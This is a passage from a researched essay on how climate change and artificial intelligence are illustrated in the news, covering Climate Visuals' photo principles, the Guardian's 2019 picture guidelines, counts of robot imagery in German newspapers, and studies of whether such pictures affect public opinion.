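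More relevant pictures also tended to be more exciting (r = 0.62) and less positive (r = −0.43). Pictures of solutions were rare among the 32 most relevant, though more common in the top half. Students with stronger environmental beliefs generally rated pictures as more relevant, even those at the bottom of the list, but their beliefs made no difference to how exciting or upsetting they found the pictures.

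These ratings fit the larger 2015 survey, in which people understood the polar bear better than any other picture. Without a caption, a picture of a woman standing in a field could be about something other than climate change. The pictures of people that did better in Lehman and colleagues' ratings mostly showed groups of protesters, who tend to carry signs about their cause.

A picture can be relevant to climate change without being persuasive, though. Lehman and colleagues wanted pictures that viewers would recognise without explanation, so that other researchers could use them in experiments, and their ranking makes sense for that purpose. Their criticism of newspapers for printing so many faces goes further than the ranking supports, since newspaper readers also have a headline and a caption. The study shows that viewers need more explanation to connect a face with climate change than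 to connect a polar bear with it.

### Which person

People in Pennsylvania could give Rokia a dollar without fearing famine. The identifiable victim effect is a claim about this kind of sympathy for someone else, but climate campaigners often want viewers to feel at risk themselves, or to think that their own country should change. A photograph of a farmer in Bangladesh might persuade a reader in Ohio to donate without changing her view of Ohio's future.

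Showing a victim closer to home brings the danger nearer but also makes it look manageable. O'Neill notes that people in the 2015 research expected Western nations, unlike developing ones, to cope and recover.

What the person is doing matters too. O'Neill describes Nerlich and Jaspal's analysis of the pictures that ran with news about a United Nations report on extreme weather. They divided the flood pictures into people "getting on with it", which they thought kept viewers at a distance, and victims in need of help. They did not test this reading on viewers, but it shows that "put a person in it" leaves open whether a man in a flooded street should be wading to work or waiting for a boat.

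Experiments haven't settled whether people respond more to victims like themselves. Kogut and Ritov found in 2007 that a single victim got more help than a group only when the victims belonged to the donors' own group. In 2011 they found that when the two groups were in conflict, identifying a victim raised help for outsiders and lowered it for the donors' own group. These findings give an editor in Manchester no clear guidance on whether to show a flooded family in Yorkshire or one in Sindh.

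A photograph of a pensioner who lives near the viewer and is clearly not coping in an overheated flat might avoid both problems. Nobody seems to have tested such a photograph against one of a distant victim or a polar bear.

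## Newsrooms and photo libraries that changed their pictures

Picture editors have to choose photographs every day, whether or not anyone has tested them. In January 2016 Climate Outreach launched a photo library called Climate Visuals, together with seven principles for choosing climate photographs. In 2019 the *Guardian* consulted the library's staff and rewrote its own picture guidelines.

### The seven principles

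The principles come from the 2015 discussion groups and survey. The example photographs below come from an online exhibition by Climate Visuals and from *Visuals & media*, Climate Outreach's advice page for communicators.

1. Show real people, not staged photo opportunities. A woman does her paperwork by the light of solar lamps in a village shop in Bihar, India, that sells solar products.
2. Tell new stories. Plants grow from seed in cones inside an underwater greenhouse, part of a research project in Italy.
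3. Show the causes of climate change at scale, because viewers get defensive about pictures of one person's habits. Drivers get out of their cars in the heat on a jammed motorway in Somerset, England.
4. Use the emotional power of impact images, but pair them with something people can do. Coal smog covers a city centre in one photograph, and in the next a man tends his rooftop garden in Kolkata.
5. Understand your audience. An offshore crane lifts the last blade into place on a wind turbine off Rhode Island. Solutions images like this one pleased people on the political left and right.
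6. Show impacts that are local but serious. Crews clear snow from a subway line in Brooklyn during the blizzard of January 2016.
7. Be very careful with pictures of protest. Amazonian women march on International Women's Day in 2020, demanding control of land that mining and oil companies want.

Some of these examples show how hard the advice is to follow. One person can plant a rooftop garden, but it won't clear the smoke from coal. The picture of a blizzard in Brooklyn is a stranger choice, because Climate Visuals warns that local pictures need a clear link to the wider problem, and without a caption, a viewer might well take a blizzard as evidence against global warming.

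The principles also allow some use of clichés. Climate Visuals accepts that pictures of polar bears and smokestacks quickly show people what a story is about, and may be useful for audiences who know little about climate change. But it objects that people who have seen these pictures many times may not want the same story again.

The library's manager, Alastair Johnstone, told weather photographers that his team had been trying to break the principles since 2016 and hadn't managed it (Johnstone (2024), *Impactful Climate Change Photography with Alastair Johnstone*). In one attempt, in January 2020, the team and O'Neill invited more than a dozen academics, along with staff from Getty Images and the World Press Photo Foundation, to criticise the principles, but left them unchanged afterwards. In another, in 2022, Climate Outreach and two German partners tested 17 pictures in six focus groups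 and a representative survey in Germany. Pictures of German floods affected people across society, while pictures of activists often put them off. Polar bears were iconic but "not sufficiently compelling".

The German study is the more useful of the two, because experts who work on climate pictures can agree with each other and still be wrong about the public. But Climate Outreach helped run both studies, and neither tested whether pictures that follow the principles change anyone's mind about climate change.

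### Paying for different photographs

Editors keep using the same pictures partly because they are cheap. Toby Smith, who ran Climate Visuals from 2019 to 2023, complained to WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, about newsrooms that pay for careful reporting and then give 40 per cent of the page to "a very badly chosen $20 picture". His programme paid photographers properly and let newsrooms use the pictures for free.

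In 2021 Climate Visuals and TED Countdown, a climate initiative, invited photographers to submit work. They received about 5,500 submissions from 150 countries, chose 100 and paid $1,000 for each. A second call, Ocean Visuals, added 93 pictures at the same price before the UN climate conference in Egypt in 2022. Fees for the two collections came to $193,000, not including the cost of staff to sort the entries. Charitable foundations, including the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, funded the ocean collection. News outlets, teachers and non-profit groups can use both collections free.

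The ocean brief turned the principles into instructions. It specified pictures of people working on the coast instead of abstract pictures of marine life, and a trawler instead of a lone fisherman to illustrate overfishing.

The library has also commissioned pictures to fill gaps it identified through research. In a British survey, pictures of air pollution conveyed the effects of climate change on health better than pictures of floods, heat stress or infectious disease. Climate Visuals and the Clean Air Fund, a philanthropic organisation, later paid four photographers to make more than 200 pictures of dirty air and its effects in Indonesia, Poland, South Africa and the UK. The survey predated Covid, and by the time of the commission a face mask was no longer a clear sign of air pollution.

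Extreme heat is harder to show. Many of the people it harms are indoors, so a photographer has to find them and persuade them to open the door, while beaches are easy to photograph. In 2024 Climate Visuals and Climate Resilience for All published guidance on images of heat, partly to steer editors away from pictures of people at the beach.

By March 2026 the library held nearly 4,000 photographs and had 15,000 registered users in more than 170 countries, according to *Climate Visuals passes 15,000 users!* (Johnstone-Hack, 2026; the same person as Alastair Johnstone). *The Times*, the *Guardian* and *New Scientist* have all published pictures from it.

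### The *Guardian* in 2019

The *Guardian* changed the terms it used for climate change before it changed its pictures. In May 2019 the editor-in-chief, Katharine Viner, told staff that "climate change" sounded "rather passive and gentle" for what scientists were describing, according to Nieman Lab's *From climate change to climate emergency, crisis or breakdown* (2019). The paper began to prefer terms such as "climate crisis" and "global heating".

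The picture rules followed in October and got much less attention, according to a columnist in Blind's *A Clear View of the World*. Fiona Shields, the paper's head of photography, wrote that a polar bear on melting ice had often been "the obvious—though not necessarily appropriate—choice" for environmental stories. She had asked Climate Visuals for advice because she was unsure how best to show the climate emergency.

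Smith (2019), in *How our Climate Visuals project is helping The Guardian rethink the images*, describes a workshop attended by more than 20 *Guardian* staff, from the sports desk and social media team as well as the commissioning editors. The advisers criticised the newspaper's existing approach and followed up with recommendations on extreme weather and on pictures for social media. The *Guardian* then wrote guidelines for its staff and for the public.

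The range of people in the room mattered. A photo desk can stop using polar bears in print, but one may still appear on Facebook if whoever posts the story picks their own thumbnail. The sports desk may cover a heatwave as a problem for a tennis tournament without thinking of it as a climate story.

Dropping polar bears was probably the smallest part of the change, though. A former staff member said the paper had already avoided them where it could in the 2000s, so dropping them would have altered few pages. Any large difference had to come from the pictures editors used in place of politicians, ice sheets and smokestacks, which filled much more of the coverage.

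Climate Outreach reports that the BBC has also deliberately moved away from pictures of polar bears, but it gives no date or figures. Getty Images worked with Climate Visuals on guidelines for companies choosing pictures for their sustainability statements. Getty's choices could have wider effects than a newspaper's because so many outlets buy from it, but these guidelines were not for news desks.

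### Staging, consent and names

Editors who use more photographs of people in climate coverage face problems they didn't have with photographs of ice, because people can be posed, misled, endangered or turned into symbols of suffering.

Audiences dislike posed pictures, but the people who supply them often think they work. Wang (2018), in *Is digital media changing the way climate change is visualised?*, described research on UN climate conferences in which government delegations and campaign groups thought that pictures of politicians, protests and humorous stunts worked best. These groups also supply many of the conference pictures.

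The brief for Ocean Visuals called for pictures that were "never staged or manipulated" and for informed consent, with communities helping to decide how photographers showed them. These aims are hard to combine, because people who know they are being photographed will probably behave a little differently. Candid photography would avoid this, but people who don't know a photographer is there haven't given consent. Photographers can reduce the effect by staying for days or weeks, which costs more.

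One of the library's air pollution pictures shows a workable compromise. A woman in Witbank, South Africa, holds her asthma inhaler at her home, one street from a mine. The scene is partly staged, but the caption explains that she is demonstrating how she uses the inhaler. It also discloses that Maria Nkosi is not her real name.

Names matter because pictures of poor people in disasters often lack them. Climate Visuals found that photographs of people displaced by climate change repeated the same few scenes: groups walking with their belongings, people crossing borders at night, families in aid camps. The pictures rarely came with any account of who the people were or what became of them. Climate Visuals explained that longer stories take time and money, and that publishers often want an anonymous picture they can reuse. A photograph of a family that fled one flood can then illustrate migration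 in general for years, in articles that have nothing to do with them.

Corner and colleagues had already suggested in 2016 that pictures of people in distress could include the subjects' own words. Another approach is to show people acting for themselves. Photo Editor's *The Daily Edit* (2025), an interview with Johnstone-Hack, reproduces a photograph of Prayogi, one of 31 Jakarta residents who in 2019 sued Indonesia's president, several ministers and three provincial governors over air pollution. He lives with the same kind of harm as many anonymous victims, but a reader who knows about the lawsuit is less likely to see him as helpless.

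However, naming people or showing their faces and villages can endanger them, for instance if they campaign against illegal logging. The ocean brief therefore told photographers to keep people and places anonymous where necessary. The library's guidance on Indigenous peoples in Central and South America, which draws on conversations in ten countries, goes further. It recommends that outsiders hand over some of the control and that Indigenous communities be able to represent themselves in full. One of the accompanying pictures shows two members of the Sapara people teaching a third to use a camera.

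### What the edge of the frame leaves out

Picture editors can also crop people out of photographs. In January 2020, Vanessa Nakate, a climate activist from Uganda, posed at Davos in Switzerland with Greta Thunberg and three other white European activists. The Associated Press, which supplies photographs to newspapers worldwide, sent out a version with Nakate cropped out. She had been standing at the edge of the group and was the only black person in it.

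The agency said its photographer, working on deadline, had cropped the picture because he found the building behind Nakate distracting. It replaced the photograph, and its executive editor, Sally Buzbee, expressed regret. Nakate told the agency on Twitter that it had "erased a continent".

None of the seven principles would have prevented this. Both versions showed real, sincere people, and a researcher counting pictures would have classified both as protest pictures. The cropped version accurately showed the four women in it. It misled people only about who else had been there, and nobody could have discovered that from the picture itself.

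Most cropping happens with far less thought, because each social media site uses a different shape. Climate Visuals demonstrates this with two photographs. One, of fishermen praying on a beach in Bangladesh, keeps its meaning in every crop. The other, of a mother and child sitting in their flooded home, loses most of its meaning in the tall, narrow shapes that Instagram uses. Photographers face the same loss when they frame a picture. Cristina de Middel, who covered the 2019 fires in Brazil, told her agency, Magnum Photos, that by choosing which piece of the scene to frame she was "losing the magnitude of it".

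### Disasters that nobody photographed

Image generators can now make a picture of a flood victim from a written description. Climate Outreach argues in an essay that such pictures can't replace photographs because there is no real person or event behind them. A generated picture actively misleads people if an outlet presents it as a record of a real disaster or doesn't label it clearly.

In March 2023, Climate Visuals asked Midjourney, a popular image generator, for the best photograph of climate change, and three of the four results showed a sad polar bear on melting ice. In February 2024, it asked for an award-winning documentary photograph of a victim of climate change. The results showed lone, anonymous people in ruined landscapes, often not white, whereas a request for a climate scientist at work often produced white people. The team calls its evidence anecdotal, but Midjourney had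 apparently reproduced several of the habits that the library was set up to change.

O'Neill, White and colleagues, including Johnstone-Hack, tested more tools more systematically in *How Does GenAI "See" Climate Change* (2025). They gave five generators seven common news topics, including flooding, heatwaves and migration, and worded each request in three ways, for 105 combinations. The simplest wording was a keyword, a more detailed one asked for a prize-winning newspaper photograph of flooding in the UK in 2024, and the third used the first five paragraphs of a BBC article. They concluded that there were "substantial barriers" to making meaningful pictures for climate stories this way.

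Better software may remove some of those barriers, but not all. A newspaper photograph of a flood in 2024 has to be taken by someone who was there, so an image generator cannot produce one afterwards.

This also exposes a weakness in the principle about real people. The discussion groups in 2015 could judge authenticity only by eye, so their reactions support using pictures that look unstaged, which software can now make too. An invented picture of a frightened man in a flooded British street could satisfy nearly every principle on the list, so Climate Outreach now puts more weight on captions and credits that identify the photographer, the place and the people. Viewers can use these details to check that the scene was real.

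Neither the essay nor the study measured whether images of invented disasters have made people trust real photographs less, though the fear is plausible. Photo agencies also have commercial interests on both sides of the debate over AI-generated images. When Climate Outreach wrote its essay, Getty Images was suing Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, while launching its own.

### Whether the changes worked

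Climate Visuals credits itself with "a significant impact" in bringing about a new visual language for climate change, and Smith described the *Guardian*'s new guidelines as proof that better communication can have environmental effects. Neither claim came with a before-and-after count of pictures or any measurement of readers.

Users downloaded pictures from the Climate Visuals library more than 4,500 times in 2024, according to its *2024's most downloaded images* (2024). The library had just over 12,000 registered users by the end of that year, so there were about three downloads for every eight users. Climate Outreach counted more than 4,000 downloads in 2025. Registrations have kept rising, but downloads don't seem to have risen with them. These numbers don't measure how many people saw the pictures, since one download by a large news outlet can reach millions, while another may end up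 in a school presentation.

The library highlighted nine pictures that were popular downloads in 2024. Going by their captions, three of them show burning olive trees, cleared forest and smog. Even people who seek out a library built around human subjects often want a picture of damage.

There is weak evidence that the wider press has changed little. The University of Exeter's *New book explores 'visual life of climate change'* (December 2025) summarised O'Neill's view that a small set of images still illustrates much of the subject and excludes many people and places. Climate Outreach agrees that clichés are pervasive. O'Neill and Climate Outreach have spent years urging editors to change and might be quick to notice failures, but their judgement casts at least some doubt on the library's claim of significant impact.

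*The Greta effect* comes closer to a before-and-after study. It examined protest pictures from 2019 and 2020 in Getty's collections and five British newspapers, along with older pictures, going back to 2001, from three of those papers. But it studied how the press portrayed the new protest movements, not the effects of any newsroom's guidelines.

A proper count would be fairly easy to carry out. The 2019 study of heatwave coverage happens to provide a baseline, because it covers the summer before the *Guardian* changed its rules. Suppose a researcher wanted an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of British heatwave pictures that show people enjoying the water, from 33 per cent that summer to 20 per cent. The sum is like the one for experiments:

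pictures needed in each period = 7.84 × (0.33 × 0.67 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.33 − 0.20)² ≈ 177

The 2019 study found only about 12 pictures per outlet, so a single newspaper would need about 15 summers to produce enough. Researchers would do better to count all of the paper's climate pictures, which would probably take only months. They would also need to compare the paper with one that had not changed its rules, because the school strikes and Extinction Rebellion's protests altered the pictures available to every picture desk in 2019.

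Even a clear change in the pictures would not show whether readers responded. The *Guardian* changed its vocabulary and its photographs within five months, so any later change in its readers' opinions could have come from either, or from the protests or the weather. Many of its readers were probably already worried about climate change. If the effect was as small as those in the experiments, it would be hard to separate in a reader survey from the effects of everything else that happened that year.

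Another newspaper could copy either the rule change or the open calls. The case shows that a large newsroom can change its rules on pictures within a year, with one workshop, some outside advice and a head of photography who wants to do it. The open calls show that $1,000 a picture attracts far more submissions than the organisers can use.

News sites could also test how readers respond to climate photographs. Many already show visitors different headlines at random and keep the one that gets more clicks. An editor could do the same with two photographs for one climate story, and record how many people opened it and how long they stayed. This would measure attention, not concern about climate change, but it would compare similar groups of readers who saw different pictures.

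## What pictures are used to illustrate AI

In December 2021, almost six years after Climate Visuals opened, a London-based non-profit launched Better Images of AI, a free library of pictures of artificial intelligence. Its aim was to replace pictures of robots and glowing brains, much as Climate Visuals aimed to replace pictures of polar bears. How common these clichés are depends on the source, though critics usually call them dominant. They appear at the top of image searches and in most of what image generators produce when asked to depict AI, but a count in six German newspapers and magazines found far more people than robots.

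### The recurring types

Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, the library's guide for people who choose or make pictures, set out the clichés most fully. The guide came from a year-long study led from the University of Cambridge. In 2022 the team held four roundtables, where journalists, academics, marketers and others described the pictures they needed, and four workshops on how to supply them. More than 100 experts took part. The guide advises against eight elements, which include these:

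- White humanoid robots, some of them deep in thought or solving equations on a blackboard.
- Human brains, usually blue and glowing.
- A robot's hand reaching towards a human one, after *The Creation of Adam*, Michelangelo's fresco of God giving life to the first man.
- Scenes borrowed from science fiction, above all the Terminator, the killer machine from the film series of that name, and androids with guns.
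- Columns of falling computer code, from the *Matrix* films, in which machines enslave humanity.

The other elements are the colour blue, white men in suits, and anything else that makes AI look human.

Leufer (2021) has a similar list on AI Myths, a website on misconceptions about AI. He adds robots doing things no robot would need to do, such as typing on a keyboard.

These lists classify pictures but don't count them. The Cambridge participants were also professionals who work with pictures of AI, and several ran AI companies, whereas the climate principles came from discussion groups and a survey of the public. But the participants could describe from experience how the clichés limit people who want something else. A researcher from Nigeria tried to imagine an illustration for a report on African women in AI and "couldn't think of anything beyond brains and neurons and blue".

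### What German newspapers printed

The most detailed count is in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, in which Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues used content analysis to check the critics' claim. They searched six national newspapers and news magazines for articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline or subtitle, published in 2019 or in the year from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. They then looked for pictures on the print pages, and three coders recorded the objects in each one, counting a scientist beside a robot as two objects.

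| | 2019 | November 2022 to October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrated articles | 125 | 464 |
| Pictures | 150 | 668 |
| Objects in the pictures | 219 | 1,009 |
| People, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| Robots, as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Computers, as a share of objects | 9% | 13% |

People were the most common subject in both periods, usually because the article was about them. Robots became less common relative to computers, and the most common computer pictures in the second period showed ChatGPT and chips. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that once journalists had used ChatGPT, they stopped imagining AI as a human-like machine and began to see it as an ordinary program.

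Counting objects instead of pictures makes robots look rarer than they were. The 67 robots in the second period could have appeared in up to one picture in ten, and the roughly 35 in 2019 in nearly one in four. The robots' share more than halved in the second period, but coverage grew so fast that the six titles printed almost twice as many robots, so a regular reader could have noticed more of them than before.

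The critics also object mainly to pictures that stand for AI itself, which most pictures of people don't. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that 37 per cent of the objects in 2019 were attempts to show AI directly, compared with 23 per cent in the later period. If those attempts include all the robots, robots made up about 43 per cent of them in 2019 and 30 per cent later. So German editors seldom tried to show AI, but when they did, they often chose a robot. The share of robots that looked human rose from 80 per cent in 2019 to 97 per cent in the later period.

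The coders in this count agreed well on what the pictures showed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.74. But the count covers only the print pages of six titles, which are among the most serious in Germany, so it doesn't show how local news sites or company blogs illustrate AI.

### Counts and snapshots from elsewhere

*The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) analysed pictures from AITopics, a website that collects news about AI. A program trained to recognise objects turned each picture into a list of numbers, and a second program sorted the pictures into ten groups with similar numbers. The researchers then interpreted the groups. Robots were the most common type and became more common between 2015 and 2019, according to a summary by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues.

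The two findings may both be right, because the periods overlap only in 2019. Pictures of robots could have become more common until then and less common once people had used chatbots. The difference could also come from the sources or the method, since a program that groups pictures by how they look may not sort them the way a human coder would.

Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also describe a 2019 conference paper by Kong on American and Chinese newspapers, with results closer to their own. People appeared in 72 per cent of the AI pictures in the *New York Times* and 85 per cent of those in *China Daily*. Pictures of AI applications typically showed a humanoid robot.

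The German count stops in October 2023, and the evidence since then is mostly single examples. On 14 January 2025, Vrabič Dežman (2025, *Images of AI*) searched Google Images for "artificial intelligence" from Amsterdam, using an anonymous browser. The results were full of brains, white humanoid robots and the colour blue. The same day he asked ChatGPT for a picture of artificial intelligence and got a metallic humanoid with a glowing, transparent brain, in front of a grid of data streams. One search and one picture can't show how common these clichés were, but they show that the clichés were still appearing more than two years after ChatGPT's release.

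Image generators may exaggerate the clichés. *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter AI Snake Oil, describes a test of Stable Diffusion soon after its release. The prompts were "artificial intelligence", "artificial intelligence in healthcare", "artificial intelligence in science", and a request for the cover image of a news article about artificial intelligence. The testers made 20 pictures for each prompt, leaving out a few that made no sense. For every prompt, more than 90 per cent of the pictures contained humanoids. Only one of the 20 healthcare pictures had anything to do with healthcare, and only one of the 20 science pictures had anything to do with science.

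For comparison, 11 of the first 20 results for "artificial intelligence" on Shutterstock, a large stock library, contained humanoids or robots. The samples are tiny, but a gap between 11 and at least 19 is too wide to be due to chance. AI Snake Oil suggests that the generator learned from stock pictures, since such tools sometimes reproduce a stock library's watermark. When the testers asked for "machine learning" instead, the robots disappeared, although most of the results were unusable. The generator had apparently learned which pictures people associate with the words "artificial intelligence". Later generators may behave differently, and Vrabič Dežman's 2025 picture is only one example.

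The split between newspapers and searches resembles the one in climate coverage, where news pages showed mostly politicians and Google showed mostly stock art.

### Why editors use them

Software doesn't look like anything. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the journalist Marina Adami admits that she has herself used pictures of robots and lines of code on a blue background. The only alternatives she could think of were screenshots of chatbots and company logos.

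Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute whom Adami interviewed, blames supply and working habits more than carelessness. Most journalists rely on stock libraries, which offer few alternatives. In many newsrooms a separate department chooses the pictures, so the reporter, who knows what kind of AI the story is about, rarely has a say. By the time anyone thinks about the picture, the article is finished and the deadline is close.

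The libraries and search engines then reinforce the choice. Vrabič Dežman argues that their ranking systems favor familiar pictures, so editors find those first and use them again. Poorly paid freelancers make most of the pictures, and he doubts that their work expresses their own views of AI. He attributes the pictures' survival largely to inertia.

Generated pictures could break this cycle or reinforce it. DW Innovation's *The visual AI revolution that isn't yet* reports that some newsrooms use image generators to avoid generic stock photography. But a generator trained on stock pictures may produce similar ones, and some of its output will end up in stock libraries and in the training data of later generators. Mustaklem thinks an editor would need a very critical eye to steer a generator away from science fiction.

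A 2018 study by Hung, cited by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, suggests that journalists may care more about a picture's composition, emotion or symbolism than about exactly what it shows. A robot is also easier to recognise than a chip in a small thumbnail.

### What the critics object to

The simplest complaint is that robots appear in stories that have nothing to do with robots. Mustaklem compares this to illustrating an article about apples with a photograph of a pear. The German count only partly supports the complaint, since 8 per cent of the articles on generative AI, such as chatbots, had a picture of a robot. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the pictures mostly matched the text.

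The researchers judged matches leniently, though. Robots most often illustrated articles on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and the researchers called this largely suitable because engineers use the method in robotics. But developers also use it to train chatbots and game-playing programs, and Dihal and Duarte point out that robots that do run on AI tend not to look human.

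Another objection is that a picture of a robot that seems to act by itself hides the people who designed it, sold it or decided to use it. Vrabič Dežman argues more broadly that glowing blue pictures leave out cheap labour, mining, energy use and financial speculation. Mustaklem suggests that pictures from the point of view of Kenyan data labellers, who tag the examples AI systems learn from, would look very different.

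People were by far the most common object in the German study, but about a fifth of them were scientists, and managers and people from the arts were also common. The researchers don't mention data labellers. Dihal and Duarte object to pictures of white men in suits because such pictures show who has power over AI and leave out everyone else who works on it. Critics of climate coverage made a similar complaint about pictures of politicians.

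The critics also argue that the pictures misrepresent what AI can do. Dihal and Duarte say that comparing AI to a brain makes people think a machine can do anything a brain can, when AI systems are "highly specialised". That was a fair description of most systems when they did their research, but it is much less accurate now that a single system can write, program and interpret photographs. Readers still learn nothing useful about how such a system works from a picture of a glowing brain, but the objection that it exaggerates the range of tasks AI can do is weaker than it was in 2023.

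The complaint about race and gender has held up better. Dihal and Duarte argue that robots with white plastic bodies or white people's features link intelligence with being white, and may discourage other people from entering the field. Leufer objects to robots with absurdly sexualised bodies. The pictures of real people in the German count also leaned towards men, whose share rose from 50 to 62 per cent. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues thought the difference between men and women was too small to show a bias. Even if they were wrong, a newspaper can say that it photographs the people in its stories, and that many of them are men. An illustrator who invents a robot can't say the same, because the robot didn't need a race or a sexualised body.

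It is less clear how the pictures are supposed to affect readers. Dihal and Duarte say that humanoids and armed androids spread fear, and that the colour blue nudges people towards acceptance. Vrabič Dežman worries that the pictures make AI seem inevitable, but thinks they have "left few fooled". These claims are inferred from the pictures, and only tests on viewers could settle them.

### What would replace them

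The guide has four principles. Honesty means showing what a system can do "and nothing more". Humanity means showing people using or building AI, and never AI as a person. Necessity means asking whether the story needs a picture of AI. For a publication about AI in agriculture, the guide recommends using pictures of farming as much as pictures of AI, and blending the two. Specificity means showing the kind of AI the story is about.

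Vrabič Dežman wants pictures that identify the companies and places behind AI and document how people develop it, which would include pictures of data centres and laboratories. AI Snake Oil suggests asking an image generator for a doctor looking at a scan on a computer rather than "artificial intelligence in healthcare". The library's pictures tend to be artistic. One is a close-up of a graphics chip that looks like a city seen from space. Another, by Jazmin Morris, shows a woman whose braids are joined by small spheres, like a diagram of a neural network, the kind of program behind most modern AI.

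These pictures are more original than pictures of robots but not always more useful. Without a caption, few readers would connect the braids with AI, just as viewers struggled to connect photographs of people with climate change. When Mustaklem worked on AI material for a healthcare client, she found no suitable pictures in the library. The library said in its guide that it lacked the funds to meet demand, particularly for pictures from the Global South.

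Photographers can photograph data centres, workers and users because they already exist. Advanced AI risk is the possibility that more capable systems cause a catastrophe, which hasn't happened. A photograph of a data centre shows a large building full of computers, and would look the same if the systems inside were harmless. A photograph of a data labeller can show low pay or distressing work, which are real problems but different from the risk of catastrophe.

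The honesty principle makes this harder. Illustrators are supposed to avoid extrapolating "into an unlikely future", so somebody has to decide which futures are unlikely. Dihal and Duarte's example is a humanoid robot with a stethoscope, which they thought nobody was likely to build. They write that humanoid robots can "sow misplaced fears about AI overthrowing or replacing humans". A researcher who thinks AI could escape human control might agree that the robot's body is misleading but reject the word "misplaced". The guide offers that researcher no way to picture the danger, because an honest picture could show only what systems can already do.

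In *Robots and Code*, Krause (2024) studied how serious German news outlets illustrated selected articles on the risks of AI between January and September 2024. He writes that science-fiction pictures of robots, androids and code are particularly noticeable where journalists describe the danger AI might pose to society and humanity. Earlier researchers had noticed the same use of science-fiction pictures in coverage of nanotechnology, whose feared consequences also could not be photographed.

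## Whether robot and Terminator pictures mislead the public

Critics usually say that robot pictures make people too afraid of AI, make its dangers seem silly, or make people fear the wrong thing, such as armed robots instead of software. Researchers have hardly tested these claims on viewers. Only one published experiment appears to have varied the picture shown with a text about AI, and the pictures by themselves did not change people's opinions. The other relevant studies are about words and films.

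### What would count as evidence

To find out whether the pictures frighten people, researchers would have to run an experiment like those on climate pictures, pairing the same story with either a robot or a plainer picture. Showing that people are *too* afraid would also require deciding how much fear is reasonable, and AI experts disagree about that.

If the pictures make the risk seem silly, people who see the robot should be less likely than others to think the danger is real or to support laws against it. This effect could hide any alarm the pictures cause. If a still from a Terminator film alarms half of an audience and makes the other half laugh, the average level of worry may not change.

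Testing whether robot pictures make people fear the wrong thing requires different questions again. A woman who sees such a picture may be as worried as before but now imagine the danger as a walking machine. Researchers would have to ask her what she expects to happen and whether she thinks AI could do serious harm in a country without robots.

Many confident statements about these pictures are not based on such tests. Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) propose in *Are the robots taking over?* that media framing helps shape how people see AI, including the dystopian view in their title, but they used no data. The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought popular stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. One said that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) easy to talk about, but that this doesn't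 make it the greatest risk. That may be right, but the expert was guessing how other people think.

### The one test of pictures

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an experiment inside a nationally representative online survey. Participants read a text presenting AI as social progress, one presenting it as a Pandora's box, both, or neither. Some also saw pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing AIs from films, while others saw no pictures. The researchers then asked about their support for developing, funding and banning AI.

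People who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. The pictures sometimes influenced opinion in combination with a text, but not on their own. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which pictures often prevail when they conflict with the words. Here the words had the clearer effect, as they did in Hart and Feldman's climate experiment.

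This is the best evidence against the claim that film robots turn people against AI, but it covers only part of the argument. The questions were about support, so we can't tell from them whether the pictures made the danger look sillier or changed what people thought it was. A person can find a picture alarming and still want the government to fund AI research, perhaps so that nobody else develops the technology first. Like some of the climate experiments, this one also showed people a picture only once. Most adults have already seen dozens of film robots, so one more may add nothing.

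### "Terminator Syndrome"

People who build AI have often blamed the press for the public's worries. Zachary Lipton, then a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, called the coverage "sensationalised crap", and others have complained in private about reporters obsessed with killer robots, Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, examined the belief that negative news coverage, and specifically pictures from the Terminator films, is to blame for public concern about AI. They called this belief, not the concern itself, "Terminator Syndrome". They worried that scientists who hold it may dismiss conversations with the public before having them.

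One study used a Google program that scores text as positive or negative on news coverage from 1956 to 2018, and found no support for the claim that the coverage was negative. Other researchers have found much the same. Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, describes a 2018 study in which nearly 60 per cent of British news articles on AI were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. A later review of 30 studies of AI coverage found mostly positive evaluations.

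These findings weaken the developers' complaint, since mostly positive reporting is unlikely to have frightened everyone. But the Google program scored only words, so an upbeat article about software that reads X-rays would count as upbeat even if it ran under a picture of a metal skull. Critics object to this kind of mismatch between text and picture, which was common in coverage of the 2019 heatwaves. Garvey and Maskal also did not study readers, so they could not say where else the public's concern came from.

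### What Britons thought AI was

*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports a survey of 1,078 people, weighted to represent the UK population. The researchers asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42 per cent described computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, and 25 per cent mentioned robots. Dihal later co-wrote the Better Images of AI guide.

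The survey then presented eight possible futures, four hopeful and four fearful, and asked people whether they had heard of each, how they felt about it and how likely it was. These were the fearful ones:

| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make us over-reliant on machines and replace humans in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 30% |
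| Please us so well that we prefer its company to people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

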